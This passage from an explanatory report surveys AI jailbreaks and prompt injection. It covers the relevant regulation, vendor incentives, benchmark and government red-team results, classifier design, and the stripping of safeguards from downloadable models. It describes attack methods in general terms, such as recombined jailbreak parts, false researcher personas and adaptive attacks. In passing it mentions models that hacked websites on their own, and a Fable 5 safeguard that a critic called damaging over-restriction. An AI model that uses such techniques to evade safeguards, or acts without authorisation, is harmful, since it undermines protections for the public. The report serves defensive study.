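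| Rules | What developers must do | Where adversarial prompts come in |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the models, reduce "systemic risks", keep them secure and report serious incidents | The Act requires "adversarial testing" but doesn't name jailbreaks in that duty |
| EU code of practice on safety and security, which is voluntary | Describe how they will meet those duties, and put suitable safeguards in place | It names jailbreaking as something safeguards should withstand |
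| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Implied |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a similar plan and report incidents within 72 hours | Implied |

The EU's AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. These systems will have to resist inputs designed to cause a mistake, which seems to cover the hidden line in a CV. The EU has postponed these rules until at least December 2027.

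Under California's law, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model could do this by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, so a developer has to consider jailbreaks when it writes its plan. But a researcher's successful jailbreak isn't in itself a critical safety incident if nobody gets hurt, so the law doesn't create a public count of jailbreaks. A stolen inbox would usually fall far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

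These laws have affected what vendors publish. Anthropic assessed the cybersecurity risk of Mythos 5.1 against its "Frontier Compliance Framework", which it wrote to comply with California's law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety policies as American and European deadlines approached. It also finds the policies have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

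In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The incidents in the news at the time mostly involved models that had hacked into websites on their own, and reports of the subpoenas don't mention jailbreaks or prompt injection.

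The FTC's inquiry could still extend to adversarial prompts. The agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials, and it can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A vendor that advertised a safeguard it knew was easy to defeat might be open to such a suit. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before the subpoenas.

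### Who gains from alarm?

Techzine suggests that Anthropic is using the Fable affair to write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic does want "strong regulation" that applies equally to all leading developers, and it helped draft the scale for judging jailbreaks. A developer that warns that its model is too dangerous for the public also advertises how capable the model is. Chris Boehm, a security executive, thought the release of Fable 5 was partly "competitive, plain and simple".

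One of Fable 5's original safeguards limited help with developing advanced language models, because Anthropic was concerned about speeding up AI progress. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts the biology and cybersecurity filters, which tell users when they block something, but calls this safeguard damaging. Anthropic's stated reason may be sincere, but the people most likely to need that help include its competitors. Anthropic (2026) later changed the safeguard so that it passes requests to an Opus model, as the others do.

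Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that vendors often have incentives to downplay jailbreaks. Confirming a universal jailbreak embarrasses a vendor that boasts about its safeguards, and a written record of the danger could help people who later sue it. Vendors also grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish, so they can rate a jailbreak as minor without anyone checking.

Vendors therefore gain from alarm about what a model can do and lose from alarm about safeguards that don't work. Anthropic's statements in June fit this pattern. The company described Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. Both statements may be true, but both suited the company. OpenAI's admission about prompt injection is more persuasive because it cast doubt on a browser the company had just launched.

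Security companies have a simpler incentive, because they sell protection against these attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* explains how the company's own product deals with OWASP's risks. Straiker does much the same, and Meiri's article on the other OWASP list promotes an Akamai firewall. This is a good reason to distrust their estimates of how common attacks are, but not to dismiss the flaw itself. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no such product to sell, also warns that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

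Gray Swan, which does paid private testing for AI companies, says it funds its public rankings itself, controls the findings and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. Its first results give that claim some support, since it ranked an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to prompt injection despite developing 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia.

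## How often do adversarial prompts still succeed?

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 jailbreaks on four leading models. Hundreds worked reliably on xAI's Grok 4.5 and none on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But British government testers found reliable jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of pre-launch testing, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

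These results are consistent with each other. FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks, while the government's testers developed some of their attacks for this system and knew more about it than an ordinary user would. Before FAR.AI ran its tests, OpenAI may also have fixed some of the weaknesses the government's testers had found.

### What a success rate depends on

Test results depend on which requests are used and what counts as a failure. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the group Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests to 134 models, and all but two models gave some useful help. But when the user claimed to be a terrorist planning an atrocity, just under 2% of requests got a usable answer. These figures can both be true, because a model that answered 2% of 627 requests would still give about 12 useful answers.

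The rate rose to 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. The group's founder, Adam Hadley, said that a model that treats the two users so differently has only been "made polite".

The number of tries can matter even more. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Real tries aren't independent. Suppose half the requests in a test can never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average for a single try is still 1%, but 200 tries would succeed on only about 49% of the requests. If 1% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average is again 1%, and extra tries don't help. An attacker who learns from each refusal might do better than the 87% expected from 200 independent tries. If the vendor bans the attacker's account after 20 tries,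 the attacker would have about an 18% chance, even if the tries were independent.

The judge can also distort the result. Timm and colleagues used a language model to judge answers and compared its verdicts with people's on 600 of them. It missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the true success rate is *r*, a judge with these error rates would report on average

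$$0.764\,r + 0.023\,(1 - r)$$

With this judge, a true success rate of 1% would be measured as 3%, and about three quarters of the reported successes would be false alarms. A true rate of 50% would be measured as 39%. The judge therefore makes strong and weak safeguards look closer in strength than they are.

Studies measure the success of adversarial prompts differently. Hong and colleagues found that some report how often a jailbreak works, while others report how likely the model is to comply or how toxic its answer is. Collections of jailbreak prompts also rarely record what the attacker needed to know or how much the attack cost.

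### MLCommons' grades

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results for 39 unnamed AI systems. Under attack, 29 dropped one grade, six dropped two, and four kept the grade they had without an attack. None scored above "Good", the middle of five grades.

The grades cover wide ranges of scores. "Good" runs from 7.7% to 23.1%, where lower is better. A system could go from 8% to 23% under attack and keep that grade, while a system that went from 7% to 8% would drop a grade.

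In February 2026, MLCommons published a plan for a more thorough benchmark but no new success rates. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that a judge's average accuracy can hide poor performance on certain kinds of attack. They couldn't tell how much of a model's apparent weakness came from the judge, and thought publishing a comparison of models would be misleading.

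Their solution is to sort attacks by mechanism and check the judge separately on each kind. Sorting also makes results easier to compare over time. If next year's benchmark contains more role-play and fewer encoded requests, a model's score could improve even if the model hasn't changed.

Each prompt gets one label, which keeps the counts simple but has the drawback described earlier for prompts that mix techniques. The plan also covers only single messages in English. It leaves out indirect prompt injection and attacks that build up over several messages.

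### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI's test allows a more direct comparison, because it names the models. Timm and colleagues broke publicly shared jailbreaks into reusable parts and added a few of their own, for a total of 67. A program combined these parts at random to make 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. The researchers had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: biology, chemistry, explosives, cyberattacks, and radiological and nuclear threats.

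FAR.AI tried every jailbreak on a small sample of the requests and dropped the jailbreaks that did badly. A jailbreak counted as "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area. The costs below are estimates of what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search. The minimum cost for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

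| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay, since most attackers don't have FAR.AI's software. In the technical report, the $58 figure for Grok is for a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and most of the jailbreaks that random search found worked in only one. The report therefore doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's summary that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every area.

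Finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations is good evidence that they are rare, but not that none exist. Even if 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. The parts allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The judge's errors probably hid some universal jailbreaks too. In biology, it missed 33% of real successes. If it missed the same share for every jailbreak, one that worked on every biology request would score 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The share must have varied, because ten of the expert's jailbreaks passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the misses make it less reassuring that none of the expert's jailbreaks passed in biology on Grok 4.5.

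Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. A universal jailbreak in this test therefore reliably gets detailed answers, but those answers might contain mistakes that would ruin an attacker's plan.

### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models before and after release. In early tests, it got past the safeguards of four models in 90% to 100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. When nearly every attack works, a success rate can't show which model is harder to break, so AISI now also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak.

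Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have found a jailbreak for every system they have tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the time needed varies greatly. For one system, an expert needed only ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, achieving the same goal took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

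Safeguards are usually strongest against biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's team of attackers, compares five hours to get past these safeguards with ten minutes to get past those for other harmful content. Some classifiers look for only one kind of misuse, so they don't stop the others.

More capable models aren't reliably safer. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters much more.

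Needing seven hours to develop a universal jailbreak isn't much protection if someone then shares it. Other attackers may need only minutes to use it, at least until the vendor finds out and blocks it.

AISI's more recent results are similar. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Some attacks on GPT-5.6 took only hours to develop, though Penligent notes that the testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they could see some of the system's inner workings.

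In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate most of the work, how long an expert needs to jailbreak a system will become a less useful measure of its safety.

### Vendors' own results

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did not refuse 8.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model itself rather than to the classifiers around it.

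A model could get a perfect score on such a test by refusing everything. OpenAI reports that Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. OpenAI says the improvement also held in longer sessions.

The next model was worse at resisting jailbreaks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had to adjust how GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Training a model to be more capable or more helpful can accidentally weaken its refusals, so a good result for one version doesn't guarantee a good result for the next.

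For prompt injection, results depend on how the model receives outside text. The security company NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 against attacks through connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as email, and 0.910 against attacks through function calling, the usual way for a developer to give a model other tools. If these scores are the share of attacks that the model resisted, about one in eleven succeeded through function calling. None of the attacks OpenAI tried through connectors did, but a new one still might.

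Each vendor chooses its own attacks and judges, so these figures can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's or Google's. But Anthropic's report of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 agrees with FAR.AI's result. A model with no known universal jailbreak can still be open to a narrower one, though. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within days of its release.

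### How classifiers help, and what they cost

The best-defended systems use classifiers in addition to the model's own refusals. The classifiers check the user's message, then read the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and what isn't. (This is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.) The list might allow questions about how vaccines work, for example, but forbid instructions for making a virus more dangerous. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of harmful and harmless examples, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on these examples. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate more examples without waiting for real attacks.

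In 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23.7%. A version from January 2026 needs less computation because it first runs a quick check of the model's internal activity and uses a more computationally intensive classifier only if something looks suspicious. Anthropic reported that this version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

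OpenAI has also added classifiers that detect cyberattacks by reading the model's internal activity. Timm and colleagues think such classifiers can be harder to fool than ones that read only text. They recommend using several kinds together, so one can catch what another misses.

Suppose a model complies with 8.5% of jailbreaks and a classifier catches 90% of harmful answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.85% of jailbreaks will succeed. But the mistakes may well be related, since a disguise that gets a request past the model's refusal training could also get it past the classifier. The success rate could then be as high as 8.5%.

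One safeguard can also hide the failure of another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model in October and November 2026. An early version rarely refused a set of biology requests about evading screening when OpenAI's classifiers were switched off. Tests with all the safeguards on did not reveal this, because every version refused the requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

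### Do fixed tests flatter the safeguards?

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that researchers often test defences inadequately, by using a list of known attacks. A real attacker can study a published defence and will keep changing the attack until something works. A defence that does very well against the list may therefore do very badly against a real attacker.

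The results for GPT-5.6 fit this argument. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak using fixed attacks, but AISI's testers, who could adapt their attacks, found universal jailbreaks in every round. AISI's greater access and the timing of the tests could explain some of the difference. Cisco (2026) similarly argues that popular benchmarks understate the danger from repeated attempts because they test only single messages. It suggests having vendors publish success rates for each kind of attack and reviewing any model whose results differ by more than 15 percentage points between types of test.

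FAR.AI accepts much of this criticism. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, said the test was deliberately easier than it could have been. Attacks that adapt to each model are often complex and expensive. The fixed test is meant to identify models that fail even against easy attacks, and Grok 4.5's result is damning regardless of what a more determined attacker could do. FAR.AI doesn't treat a pass as proof of safety.

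Fixed tests also make comparisons fairer, because if a skilled attacker spends a week on one model and a day on another, the results partly reflect the difference in time. Testing random combinations seems to have revealed much the same weaknesses as the expert found. Across the five areas for Grok and Gemini, the ranking of weak points was almost identical under the two methods, with a correlation of 0.93, though the expert's attacks worked more often, which was the main difference.

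Adaptive tests can exaggerate the danger. An official tester can send thousands of failed prompts without losing access, but real attackers risk a ban each time they try. OpenAI also applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher-risk. These measures are a good defence against someone who has to experiment on the vendor's own system, but less useful against someone who uses a finished jailbreak that another person developed.

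### Models that anyone can download

None of these account controls work on a model that attackers run on their own computers. Attackers can switch off the classifiers and use cheap, well-known methods to remove the model's refusals. The developer can't fix jailbreaks in copies that people have already downloaded. AISI's experts broke such models very quickly, and Davies reports that they were 15 times easier to compromise than closed models.

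Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 models that had already been altered to remove their refusals, and all 13 failed. The group says people can strip the safeguards from leading models within three days, according to The National. An attack success rate means little for these altered models, since a user can get a harmful answer by asking directly.

A company that offers a downloadable model through its own website can still add classifiers there, so the same model may be well protected on that site and unprotected elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism wants companies that host or list altered models to keep those that fail a safety test out of search results and app stores, and to check the identity of anyone who wants one. It also wants developers to measure, before releasing a model, how easily others could strip its safeguards.

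Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model might be a more lasting protection. AISI reports early evidence that developers can do this by removing certain material from the training data without losing useful abilities, but it isn't yet clear how well this works in practice. It might also do little against an attacker who can give the model the missing information.

Even if the best closed models had perfect safeguards, other developers would eventually build equally capable models without them, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. AISI therefore sees strong safeguards as a way to delay cheap, widespread misuse of a new ability. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by fixing software that the next downloadable model could help people attack.
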